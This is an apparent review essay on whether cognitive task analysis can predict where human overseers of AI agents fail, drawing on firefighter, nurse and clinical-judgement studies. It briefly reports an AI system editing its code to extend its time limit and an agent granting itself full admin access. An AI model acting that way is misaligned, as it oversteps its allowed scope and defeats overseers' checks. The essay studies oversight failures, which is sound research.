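# Can cognitive task analysis predict where human oversight of AI agents will fail?

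## What overseers of AI agents do and how they can fail

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many actions on its own, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. An overseer is the person who must notice and stop the agent's harmful or wrong actions. Companies and public bodies appoint overseers, often without first testing whether a person can do the job.

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out which signs a skilled worker looks for, how the worker judges them, and what the worker has to know. Its practitioners use structured interviews, observation and simulation, and they developed the methods by studying people such as firefighters, military commanders and nurses. It is an open question whether these methods can predict where overseers of AI agents will fail before an agent goes live.

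### Four forms of oversight

Suppose a web shop asks a coding agent (an agent that writes and runs software) to merge duplicate customer accounts in its live database. The agent looks through the database, writes a script that treats two accounts with the same email address as one customer, tests the script on a copy, and then runs it on the live database. The matching rule is wrong because some couples share an email address, and the script will combine two people's orders in one account without an error message. The developer who set the task is also the overseer, and has four chances to notice the fault.

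If the developer approves actions one at a time, the agent stops before each command and waits for a yes or no. The developer sees the exact command but little of the reasoning behind it, and a request to run the merge script on the live database looks like what the developer asked for.

With plan approval, the agent writes out its steps and waits for the developer to accept them before it starts. The plan probably includes the matching rule in plain words, so this is the easiest time to object. But the agent may depart from the plan. Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents revise their plans as they work, when they meet errors and fill gaps.

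Watching in real time means following the agent's actions as they happen and being able to interrupt them. A developer who was watching and expected 300 merged accounts would spot the fault from a count of 4,000, but one with no number in mind might not. An auditor checks the work afterwards and has time to read the script line by line, but by then some customers may have seen each other's orders.

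Passi and Singh, who did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, add that users shape the work before it begins by setting the agent's permissions and limits. They call this steering. They also describe a problem with every form of oversight, which is that users lose much of the benefit of having an agent if they review every action, but can't really oversee it if they see too little.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Anthropic takes the low figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may be right, but the gap between the two figures is weak evidence of it, because most single actions are harmless and a plan gives users far more to disagree with.

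Many users skip the approvals altogether. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news article on an Anthropic usage study, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give the agent even more freedom. In August 2026 Anthropic began making an automated check the default for individual and team subscribers. The check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The company still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, which would seem to include the web shop's merge.

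### What makes an overseer effective

*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, defines human oversight as people monitoring and intervening in tasks that an AI system supports, typically while the system runs. The aim is "sufficiently mitigating risks", so an overseer can do the job well without catching everything.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of the same seminar, Gaube, Langer and colleagues add that oversight must be deliberate. An organisation must have given somebody the job, so a colleague who happens to glance at the log does not count. They judge oversight by whether it makes harms rarer or less severe. Their definition also includes slower work on records from days or weeks, such as auditing.

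According to Langer and colleagues, effective oversight depends on four conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which Langer co-authored, set out these conditions earlier.

- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. Perfect knowledge is not necessary.
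- Causal power: the overseer can change what happens. A broken stop button gives no such power, and neither does a stop command that reaches the database after the merge has finished.
- Self-control: the overseer is in a fit state to pay attention, decide and follow through. Lack of sleep can take this away. So can the job itself, as when someone oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles and the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
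- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to prevent the harm. Sabotage is the extreme case, and a conflict of roles is a more ordinary one.

Sterz and colleagues illustrate a conflict of roles with a hiring manager who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfair rankings by the AI system. The web shop's developer, who wants the merge done by this evening, has a similar conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects overseers' intentions to the design of their job, since overseers have to stay motivated. Bad job design can also lead overseers to intervene too much. Sterz and colleagues mention overseers who override a system's output to feel needed.

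On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold. But each is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much is enough in a given setting. A manager can use the conditions as a checklist for an oversight role, but finding the step at which one will fail requires a closer look at the work.

### Four kinds of breakdown

A breakdown is a point in the work where the overseer lets through something it is their job to catch. The faulty merge could get past the developer in at least four ways.

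- Overload, where the work makes more demands than the overseer has time or attention for: five agents ask for approval in the same minute, and the developer accepts the merge without opening the script.
- Habituation, the fading of attention to a request that the overseer has seen and approved many times: the merge request looks like the sixty harmless ones before it, and the developer presses "yes" unread.
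- Missing knowledge: the developer reads the matching rule carefully but does not know that some of the shop's customers share an email address.
- Missing evidence, where the overseer checks but the check could not have revealed the fault: the developer runs the shop's automatic tests and all of them pass, because no two customers in the test data share an address.

The last case involves a silent defect, a fault that passes the visible checks and gives no warning.

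Gaube and colleagues offer a way to distinguish some of these failures. They treat monitoring as a search for cues, the signs a skilled person uses to judge what is happening. The overseer gathers cues until they justify stepping in. The search can fail because a cue is unavailable, or because the overseer misses it or misreads it. Missing evidence makes cues unavailable, missing knowledge mostly leads the overseer to misread them, and overload and habituation cause the overseer to miss cues that are on the screen.

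Lack of knowledge and missing evidence are the two failures that are easiest to confuse. A rough test is whether a more expert person, with the same screen and the same amount of time, would have caught the fault. If so, the first overseer lacked knowledge; if not, the evidence was missing. Extra time can similarly distinguish overload from habituation, since it helps an overloaded overseer but does little for one who has stopped reading.

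Incidents inside Anthropic show that dangerous requests can look ordinary. When someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The automated check caught this, but an overseer who did not know what that role permits would have seen a routine grant of access. Anthropic also notes that sending code to a repository, a shared store for source files, can be routine or a leak depending on whether outsiders can read that repository. If the approval request does not show who can read it, an overseer cannot tell which it is, even by reading the command carefully.

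Real breakdowns will often have several causes, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, can make all of them worse. Sterz and colleagues note that this bias is especially likely when a system is reliable, because it is then rational to pay attention to other things. If it has no bad consequences for long enough, it can become what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". One can rarely identify the cause of a breakdown from a record of approvals alone. This also makes it harder to interpret Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, most of whom approved a planted dangerous command.

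Oversight can also fail because the overseer lacks the causal power to intervene or does not care. An engineer can find a broken stop button by pressing it, but it is much harder to check in advance what an overseer will fail to notice or understand.

### What a prediction has to get right

As an invented example, suppose an analyst studies a 40-step oversight job before the agent goes live and marks the steps where overseers are likely to fail. Researchers then find out whether overseers fail at each step.

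| | Overseers failed | Overseers coped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst predicted failure | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Analyst predicted no failure | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| Total | 8 | 32 | 40 |

The hit rate is the share of real failures that the analyst predicted, here 6 of 8, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound steps that the analyst wrongly marked, here 8 of 32, or 25%. A prediction is informative only to the extent that the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate. An analyst who marked all 40 steps would score 100% on both, and one who tossed a coin for each step would score about 50% on both.

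The false-alarm rate also differs from the share of warnings that turn out wrong. In the table, the false-alarm rate is only 25%, but 8 of the 14 warnings are wrong. When failures are rare, even a good analyst will send a manager to fix many steps that did not need it.

The hardest number to obtain is the 2, the number of failures that the analyst missed. In a live system, an organisation usually learns of a breakdown because it did harm. For example, one of the couples in the web shop's database complains, and someone traces the complaint back to the merge. Other couples may never notice, or may say nothing, and those breakdowns are recorded as successful work. A hit rate based only on known failures may then be too high. Researchers can address this with seeded errors, which they plant to see whether the overseer catches them.

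A finished task is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Passi and Singh give an example from the company Sakana AI's tests of its AI Scientist, a system for automating research. When experiments ran over their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. The testers noticed, but a user who looked only at the final result might well have missed it. Better agents will fail less often, but Passi and Singh argue that this makes the remaining failures harder to notice, because people grow complacent. It also leaves an organisation with fewer known failures to learn from.

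Predicting oversight failures before deployment is useful because an organisation can still change the staffing, the screen or the agent's permissions before anyone gets hurt. Analysing a job on paper can reveal weaknesses. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. Only outcomes could show whether the pair would have let a bad decision through. Organisations would still have work to do after a good prediction, as Langer and colleagues expect them to reach effective oversight only through repeated evaluation and redesign.

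Ben Green, whose review of 41 policy documents Sterz and colleagues discuss, wants evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone requires them to. European lawmakers have required oversight without waiting for such evidence. The European Commission's *Article 14* text of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for those that fall under the EU's product legislation.

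### Three positions

Researchers disagree about how to predict where overseers will fail. Practitioners of cognitive task analysis hold that structured interviews with skilled people, backed by observation and simulation, can identify the cues and judgements a job depends on and where an overseer is likely to go wrong. Researchers in the heuristics-and-biases school, who study systematic errors of judgement mostly through controlled experiments, would plant errors in an agent's work, ask people to review it and count how many errors they miss. Workload modellers would use the number of agents, how often each one needs attention and how long each check takes to calculate the overseer's workload, and would expect failures where the work requires more time than the overseer has.

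## The case for interviewing experts: how cognitive task analysis works

Practitioners of cognitive task analysis start from the observation that a job's manual tends to leave out the hardest parts of the job. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) mentions the rule that firefighters should get out if the roof is about to collapse. The rule is little use to an officer who can't tell when a roof is about to collapse, but experienced officers often can. At one factory fire in the study, a commander heard that part of the roof felt spongy, went up to check, and ordered everyone off it. Any roof can feel spongy to an inexperienced firefighter, who can only learn to tell safe roofs from dangerous ones by walking on both.

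Watching people work does not fill the gap either. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) traces the phrase "cognitive task analysis" to the 1970s, when machines were taking over physical and repetitive work and existing methods mostly recorded what workers visibly did. Overseeing an AI agent is an extreme case of work an observer can't see. A film of the web shop's developer reading the screen and pressing "yes" to approve the merge would look much the same whether or not the developer had understood the matching rule.

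The people who developed these interviews mostly belong to naturalistic decision making, a research school that studies how experienced people decide in real work. Gary Klein, who helped found it, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped found the rival heuristics-and-biases school, wrote a paper about their differences, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The paper describes naturalistic researchers as people who admire experts and want to find out what is obvious to an expert and invisible to everyone else. These researchers also accept that experts can't reliably explain why they decided as they did, so the interviewer asks about particular incidents and infers from the answers which cues the expert was using.

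For oversight, the argument is that an analyst who knows what a skilled reviewer notices can check whether the person assigned to the job could notice it too.

### The critical decision method

In the critical decision method, an interviewer uses set questions to take an expert through one difficult past incident several times. Klein and two colleagues published it under that name in 1989, but its main steps were already in the interview guide for the firefighter study. One incident in that study, a fire at a chemical plant with storage tanks that might explode, shows what each step produces.

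1. **Choosing an incident.** The interviewer asks for a recent case that was a challenge. The guide prefers serious incidents, because standard procedure is less likely to have settled what to do, and adds that errors of judgement can be particularly informative. At the chemical plant, the commander had to put out the fire and also keep the tanks from exploding.
2. **Building the timeline.** The expert first tells the whole story without interruption. The interviewer then goes back over it and puts the events in order, with their rough duration and what the expert knew at each point. The plant's timeline runs as follows: the commander has crews spray the tanks with water, shuts off the water, has them apply foam, learns that runoff has seeped into the basement next door, and calls for more crews.
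3. **Probing each decision.** The interviewer asks what the goal was, what information the expert had, which other options there were and how the expert chose. In the switch from water to foam, the goal was to cool the tanks before smothering the fire. The cues were the heat waves and steam coming off the tanks. The other option was to start with foam, which is normally the first choice for a chemical fire.
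4. **Asking what a novice would have missed.** The interviewer asks how a less experienced officer might have acted and where mistakes are most likely. A novice at the plant might have used foam straight away, or used foam and water together, which would have diluted the foam.

In the third and most delicate step, Klein and colleagues asked officers to recreate what they were seeing, hearing and thinking at that moment. They avoided simply asking "why?" because people tend to answer with a theory about themselves.

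The fourth step of the interview comes closest to a prediction, because the answer can name a decision, a likely error and the knowledge that would prevent it. But the answer is also one person's guess about how other people behave. The officers in the firefighter study had 23 years of experience on average, which means many of them were describing a stage of their career they had left long ago.

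This takes a lot of work. The interviews generally lasted two hours, and most had two interviewers. Coding each incident then took three to seven hours, or about 100 to 220 hours for 32 incidents. Militello adds that interviewers need practice, and that new ones struggle even to get a suitable incident from the expert.

### How fire commanders decide

Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 officers in 1985, each with at least 12 years of experience, and identified 156 decision points in the 32 incidents. They defined a decision point as a moment when the officer could have done something else. They expected officers who were short of time to compare only two options, and they thought this was a radical hypothesis.

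It turned out to be too cautious. The officers compared options at fewer than 12% of the decision points. At more than 80%, they recognised a familiar kind of situation and responded in the usual way. By their own estimate, they made 78% of their decisions in less than a minute, and most did not feel they had been making decisions at all.

Klein and colleagues drew the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. In this model, an experienced person matches the situation to a prototype, a general pattern formed from many similar cases. The prototype comes with expectations about what will happen next and a queue of responses, with the most typical first. The person considers these responses one at a time, without comparing them with each other. If there is time, they imagine carrying out the first response. If it works in their imagination, they do it. If it nearly works, they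 adjust it, and if it doesn't, they move on to the next one.

One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging face down from the supports of a highway sign. The standard harness fastens from the front, and the commander imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and the crew. A rescue strap had the same drawback, and the commander could not think of another way to use it that was simple enough for the crew. The fourth idea was a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder and which can be put on from behind. The commander considered all these options in less than a minute. But ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman slipped out of it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. Tying a rope to her wrists would have been simpler and safer, but firefighters no longer thought of rope as a main rescue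 tool, and the commander did not think of it until afterwards.

The expectations matter as much as the responses. In another incident, a captain was spraying water on flames in a house, but it had no effect. The room was very hot and oddly quiet. The captain ordered the crew out without knowing what was wrong, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. The captain put this down to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think the cue was the mismatch between this fire and how such fires usually behave.

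If the model also holds for overseers, an experienced one who recognises a request as typical will approve it without considering refusing. This works well as long as dangerous requests look or behave differently from safe ones, but the web shop's merge request has no warning sign comparable to the quiet room.

Recognition also fails when experienced people face a situation unlike any they have seen. One fire in the study broke out at an oil pumping station in midwinter. The local fire chiefs had long experience with another kind of fire but had never seen one like this. They argued over options for days and achieved little, and the fire took a week to contain. Klein and colleagues credit the success largely to consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what to do.

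The numbers depend partly on the researchers' judgment, because they had to infer many of the decision points. When an officer could not think of an alternative, the interviewers sometimes suggested one, and the moment then counted as a decision made without comparison. The researchers also did not formally check whether two coders would classify the same decision in the same way. However, the interviewers looked first for signs of deliberate comparison and accepted another description only when they found none, so their questions favored the opposite result from the one they got. Kahneman and Klein write that later studies have replicated the model in several fields, including military command and the management of offshore oil installations.

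I think the finding that commanders rarely compare options is probably sound.

The study is weaker evidence about failure, because Klein and colleagues studied how officers made decisions, not whether the decisions were correct. They present the interviews as a source of hypotheses rather than as firm evidence for the model.

### Nurses, doctors and a naval disaster

A study of neonatal intensive care nurses comes closer to testing whether experts' judgements are right (Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, 1993, as described by Kahneman and Klein). The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how they knew. By taking them through specific incidents, the researchers identified a range of cues and patterns. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite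 of the signs of infection in adults.

Crandall and Gamblian confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital and built a course for new nurses around them. According to Militello, an independent group of nurses judged the findings accurate, useful and specific.

This is the school's best example of knowledge that no manual contained. It also shows how an interview could support a prediction. If some signs in babies are the reverse of those in adults, a nurse who moves from an adult ward is likely to misread them, and an analyst could say so before the nurse's first shift. Interviews about remembered incidents can't show how often the same nurses suspected an infection in a healthy baby, and without that number nobody can work out a false-alarm rate for their judgement.

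Later studies added less experienced people for comparison. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, used the critical decision method with 14 experienced neonatal nurses and 5 less experienced ones from three hospitals. The experienced nurses averaged ten years in neonatal intensive care, and the others averaged two. Nurse managers had nominated the experienced group as experts in assessing patients. The less experienced group was too small to measure how often newer nurses overlook things, though it could suggest what they overlook.

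Militello (2026) describes a project at a children's hospital in Cincinnati that trained doctors on simulated cases. The team first conducted 14 interviews with doctors, from interns to senior staff, and collected 23 incidents involving patients who had or might have had sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that is easy to miss early on. They used these incidents to build scenarios on a patient simulator, and included cues that such training usually leaves out. For example, they wrapped the mannequin's hands and feet in ice because cold limbs are a sign of poor circulation.

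Eighteen doctors then each worked through three sepsis scenarios. They recognised sepsis in only 19 of the 54 runs (35%), so the team had found situations in which doctors fail. Militello also takes the results as evidence that experts did better than novices. Experts had 2.6 times the odds of recognising sepsis, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 13.8, which is compatible with no difference. And since the team set out to build hard cases, the result does not show that they could have told hard cases from easy ones.

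The US Navy became interested in the subject after July 1988, when the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew made this mistake despite having some of the Navy's most advanced technology. Kahneman and Klein report that the Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Naturalistic decision making emerged from a 1989 meeting where 30 researchers who studied firefighters, nuclear plant controllers, military officers and others looked for common ground.

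This school began in response to a catastrophic failure by trained professionals, so critics are wrong to say that it only celebrates experts. But this history is weak evidence that its methods can predict failures. Investigators who know how an incident ended can identify the cue that the crew misread far more easily than they could have beforehand, among the hundreds of cues on a warship's displays.

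### A shorter method for non-specialists

The Navy also wanted a version that its course designers could use without long training. *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) describes the result, which consists of three interviews and a table.

- **Task diagram.** The expert breaks the job into three to six steps and says which of them need difficult thinking. For the web shop's merge, the steps might be setting the task, reading the plan, approving the commands and checking the accounts, with a circle round the second and the fourth.
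- **Knowledge audit.** The interviewer asks for examples of particular kinds of skill, such as noticing what others miss, spotting anomalies or knowing when equipment is misleading. For each example, the expert explains which cues and strategies they used and why a beginner would find it hard. One fire commander said that rescuers in a dark, smoky building should listen for a victim's breathing, and that the noise of their own breathing makes this difficult.
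- **Simulation interview.** The expert works through an invented incident, which can be as simple as a page of text, and then explains what they would do at each major event, how they read the situation, what cues they relied on and which errors a beginner might make. Given a fire in a badly constructed building, a commander listed cracking walls, groaning floors and popping metal girders as signs of collapse.
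- **Table of cognitive demands.** The analyst combines the interviews into rows, with columns for the difficult element, why it is difficult, common errors, and the cues and strategies that experts use. In the row on finding victims, the common error is to mistake one's own breathing for a victim's. The strategy is for both rescuers to stop, hold their breath and listen.

The simulation interview is appealing for studying AI agents because the expert does not need to have lived through the incident. An analyst could describe the faulty merge on one page and ask several experienced database administrators where they would have stopped it. However, the analyst has to think of the fault first.

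Militello and colleagues tested the method on 23 graduate students who knew nothing about the jobs they would study. Twelve interviewed fire commanders, and eleven interviewed Navy electronic warfare technicians, who identify threats from radar and other signals. All the students received a two-hour introduction to cognitive task analysis. About half the students in each field also took a six-hour workshop on the method, while the rest interviewed in any way they liked.

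More than 90% of the entries in the tables produced by students who used the method concerned thinking and judgement, as intended. An experienced instructor in each field estimated that at least 90% of the content was knowledge that only experienced people were likely to have. Instructors rated 92% of the students' learning objectives for firefighters as accurate, but only 54% of those for electronic warfare, where the students struggled with the technical vocabulary.

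Militello and colleagues found few differences between students who had taken the workshop and those who hadn't, although the workshop students felt more confident. The groups were small and the students varied a lot, so the study could have missed a real advantage. Militello and colleagues also suggest that the introduction, which explained the table to everybody, may have taught the students much of what they needed. If so, knowing what to look for matters more than following the exact questions.

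Two other results matter more for prediction, because they suggest that an organisation that used a different analyst or interviewed different experts might well get a different list of weak points. First, students who used the same method mostly listed different difficulties, partly because each had heard only two experts. Militello and colleagues normally recommend three to five. Second, two electronic warfare instructors gave the same importance rating to only 34% of the students' changes to a training manual, apparently because the instructors had served on different types of ship.

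### From a table to a prediction

A table of cognitive demands describes what a job requires. To turn it into a prediction, an analyst compares each row with the person who will do the job and the screen they will use. A reasonable rule is to mark a step as likely to fail if it needs a cue that the interface hides, knowledge that the overseer lacks, or two judgements at once. The invented entries below show how this might look for the web shop.

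| Step | What an expert would use | What the developer has | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the plan | Knowledge that some couples share an email address | No experience with the shop's customers | Likely to fail: knowledge lacking |
| Approve the live run | The number of accounts that the script will merge | A request that shows the command but no number | Likely to fail: cue hidden |
| Watch the run while a second agent asks for approval | The running count, and the details of the other request | Enough time to follow only one of them | Likely to fail: two judgements at once |
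| Confirm that a backup exists | The date and size of the backup file | Both on the screen, and the knowledge to read them | Likely to cope |

The last column is the analyst's inference, not something experts said in interviews or a product of the method. *Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA)*, Militello and Hutton's 1998 journal paper on the method, presents it as a way to inform the design of training and interfaces. A meta-analysis of training studies favours courses built on cognitive task analysis, but this does not show that the method can correctly predict who will fail where.

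The inference can go wrong even if every interview is accurate, because an expert's cue may be only one of several ways to catch a fault. For example, the developer in the second row might not see the number of accounts but might still remember that the test on the copy took suspiciously long. Experts may also be wrong about which cues they use, since people's reports of their own thinking have well-known limits.

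Cognitive task analysis may also predict failures that don't happen. Interviewers ask why a step is hard and what a beginner would get wrong, but rarely ask which steps people manage without trouble. Nearly every step in a skilled job is difficult for somebody, so an analyst who predicts failure at every step with an entry in the "common errors" column will raise many false alarms. To avoid this, the analyst has to decide how hidden a cue must be, or how much knowledge an overseer must lack, before a step counts as likely to fail. The published method gives no threshold, so two analysts with the same table could make different predictions.

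The three marks cover missing evidence, missing knowledge and a simple form of overload, but not habituation. The critical decision method is poorly suited to finding habituation because interviewers choose unusual incidents, which people remember better than routine ones. An overseer can describe in detail the day an agent nearly deleted a database, but is unlikely to remember the sixtieth harmless request of an ordinary afternoon, or whether they read it.

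## The case for measuring errors: the heuristics-and-biases school

Cognitive task analysis begins with people whose colleagues regard them as experts. Researchers in the heuristics-and-biases school think this is a bad starting point, because experienced professionals often feel sure of judgements that are little better than guesses, and their errors follow patterns they can't see themselves. If so, an interviewer who asks overseers about the hard parts of their job won't hear about any errors they make in the parts that feel easy. These researchers would rather plant faults in the agents' work and count how many the overseers miss.

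### Formulas that beat clinicians

This scepticism goes back to a monograph that the psychologist Paul Meehl published in 1954. He reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts made by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts from simple statistical formulas. The outcomes included academic success, reoffending and violence. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had but were more accurate in almost every study. Meehl thought one reason was that clinicians who discussed an individual case ignored the base rate, meaning how common the outcome is overall. If only 2 in 100 patients of some kind ever become violent, a forecast of violence needs very strong evidence, however threatening the patient seems.

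Clinicians are also inconsistent. Goldberg (1970) asked 29 of them to decide from personality test results whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The test profiles came from 861 patients with an independent diagnosis. For each clinician, Goldberg then worked out a formula that imitated the clinician's judgements:

judgement = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁ + e

Here x₁ to x₁₁ are the patient's scores on the test's 11 scales, the w's are the weights this clinician seemed to give them, and e is whatever the weights do not explain. The imitation uses the same weights but leaves out e. On new cases, it was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated.

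If e had mostly contained insight, such as an ability to spot revealing combinations of scores, dropping it would have made the judgements worse. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that e was mostly noise. The same clinician often judges the same profile differently on another day.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on interviews. Even if an interviewer finds out exactly which cues a clinician uses and how much each one counts, the clinician will still apply them inconsistently from patient to patient. In the same way, a developer who knows that the number of merged accounts matters may check it on Monday and forget on Friday.

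By 2000, Grove and colleagues had combined 136 studies, most of them from clinical psychology and medicine. The formula was better in 63, the clinician was better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface in which Meehl wrote that such studies had "overwhelmingly" come out the same way as the early ones. That is fair for the 71 studies that found a difference, since the formula did better in 89% of them. But clinicians did as well as the formula in almost half of the 136 studies. Such a result may be a good reason to use the formula, which is usually cheaper, but it doesn't imply that the clinician will fail.

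Medical diagnosis also provides contrary evidence. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes from a limited number of studies that diagnostic rules are rarely superior to doctors' judgement. Whichever of the two missed fewer diagnoses generally also ruled out the disease in fewer people.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955 while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After watching the candidates in field tests and interviewing them, he felt strongly that he knew each one and could tell how they would do in training and in combat. Statistics from the officer school then showed that the assessments had almost no value as forecasts, but he still felt just as sure that he understood the next candidate. He called such unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

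Knowing the right rules does not necessarily help. In the school's first experiment, in 1969, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked statisticians and experts on research methods, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would include in various studies. The participants relied on intuition instead of rules they certainly knew, and chose badly. If overseers behave like this, the web shop's developer may fail even to confirm the backup, the only step marked as likely to go well in the table of predictions.

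One source of such errors is attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a harder one. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a student about to graduate who could read fluently at age four. When asked to guess her average grade, most people immediately think of a grade as impressive as her early reading. They have judged how precocious she was and translated that judgment into a grade.

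Suppose Julie's early reading was 2 standard deviations above average, and the correlation between early reading and final grades is 0.2. The best guess for her grades is only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 standard deviations above average, but people who expect her grades to be as exceptional as her early reading mistakenly guess 2.

A wrong answer feels the same as a right one. Kahneman and Klein write that people's confidence often depends much more on how well the information fits together than on how good it is. Flimsy, repetitive evidence therefore tends to make people overconfident.

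### What the school would predict for overseers

An overseer who reads an agent's work gets a lot of repetitive evidence. In the web shop, the agent writes the plan, the script and the summary, and in all three it treats accounts with the same email address as one customer. This shows only that the agent has been consistent, but on the school's account it would still reassure the developer.

The developer is also likely to substitute an easier question, judging whether the request looks like the task they set rather than whether the merge will damage any customer's records.

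Anchoring, in which a starting value pulls later estimates towards it, would make this worse. Suppose researchers ask one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, ask another group the same about $30,000, and then ask both to estimate the average. Kahneman and Klein would expect the two groups' estimates to differ by as much as $35,000, because the high figure brings Mercedes to mind and the low one brings Volkswagens to mind. Participants confidently deny that the first figure influenced them.

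An overseer's anchor is the agent's report. A developer who first reads "4,000 duplicate accounts found" will probably think of reasons why a shop might have so many duplicates. A developer who had to write down an estimate before reading the report would be harder to reassure. An experimenter could test this by giving both groups the same faulty merge and comparing how often they stop it.

The school would also expect automation bias, in which an overseer may accept a wrong recommendation or fail to look for a problem because the machine has not reported one. The second form is more dangerous with defects that trigger no warning. Both can occur even when the overseer has the relevant knowledge. Harvard SEAS reports earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people accepted incorrect AI suggestions even when they could have made the right decision on their own. An analyst who had checked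 only what these people knew would have predicted that they would decide correctly.

Finally, the school would predict that overseers' confidence does not fall when they miss faults, because missing a fault feels just like reviewing sound work. To test this, researchers could ask overseers how confident they are after each review. If average confidence is 85% both when they catch a fault and when they miss one, a manager cannot detect the misses by asking overseers whether they are coping.

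These predictions cover the conditions under which overseers fail, but not which of the 40 steps in a job will go wrong. To predict that, the school would have to test each step, as Anthropic tested one by planting a dangerous command for paid testers. Somebody must also choose which faults to plant. A psychologist who has never merged a customer database is unlikely to think of couples who share an email address, so the experimenters may need the interviewers' help.

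### Experiments on AI advice with explanations

Recent experiments bear on some of these predictions, although their participants reviewed single recommendations rather than agents' work. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each participant judged 12 photographs with and without an AI system's prediction. Xu and colleagues chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two.

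Some participants saw only the prediction and the system's confidence in it. Others also saw an explanation written by a large language model, which gave plausible reasons for the prediction whether or not the prediction was correct. The table shows how the AI's help changed lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
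| Prediction with written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations raised overall accuracy, the usual measure, the most. The AI was right in 10 of every 12 cases, so a 13.4-point gain when it was right outweighed a 21.1-point loss when it was wrong, for an average gain of about 7.7 points. But an organisation appoints an overseer for the cases in which the AI is wrong, and explanations reduced accuracy the most in those cases. A company that measured only overall accuracy would have chosen the version that made its overseers worse at catching the AI's errors.

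Results from two other groups show whether training protects people from wrong advice. Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong AI advice hardly affected them. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu's explanation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people use the AI's reasons to form an opinion.

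That may be true, but the physicians' result is weak evidence for it. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so there were very few correct answers that bad advice could change. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

Xu and colleagues also tried to find out who defers to the AI. They counted people as deferential if they were correct only on photographs that the AI had also got right. These people had been less accurate before they saw any advice, and Xu and colleagues infer that those who most need help are the easiest to mislead. But the link between low accuracy and deference follows partly from the definition, because someone who is bad at the task will often be wrong on the few photographs the AI got wrong, even if they ignore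 its advice.

The evidence on anchoring is mixed. In most conditions, more participants were deferential when they saw the AI's answer before making their own judgement. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share who were deferential rose by 19 percentage points. Among lay people it rose by about 8 points, but this was not statistically significant, and the order made no difference to either group's final accuracy. Xu and colleagues call their results clear evidence that doctors should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which seems too strong.

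The prediction about confidence fit the results well for lay people but poorly for physicians. When the AI was wrong, written explanations weakened the link between lay people's confidence and their accuracy, and Zewe reports that lay people became more confident in their wrong answers. Physicians with written explanations were better at telling when they were right, with a correlation between confidence and accuracy of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. So at least some trained people can have a useful sense of their own reliability, which one would not expect from the school's general account.

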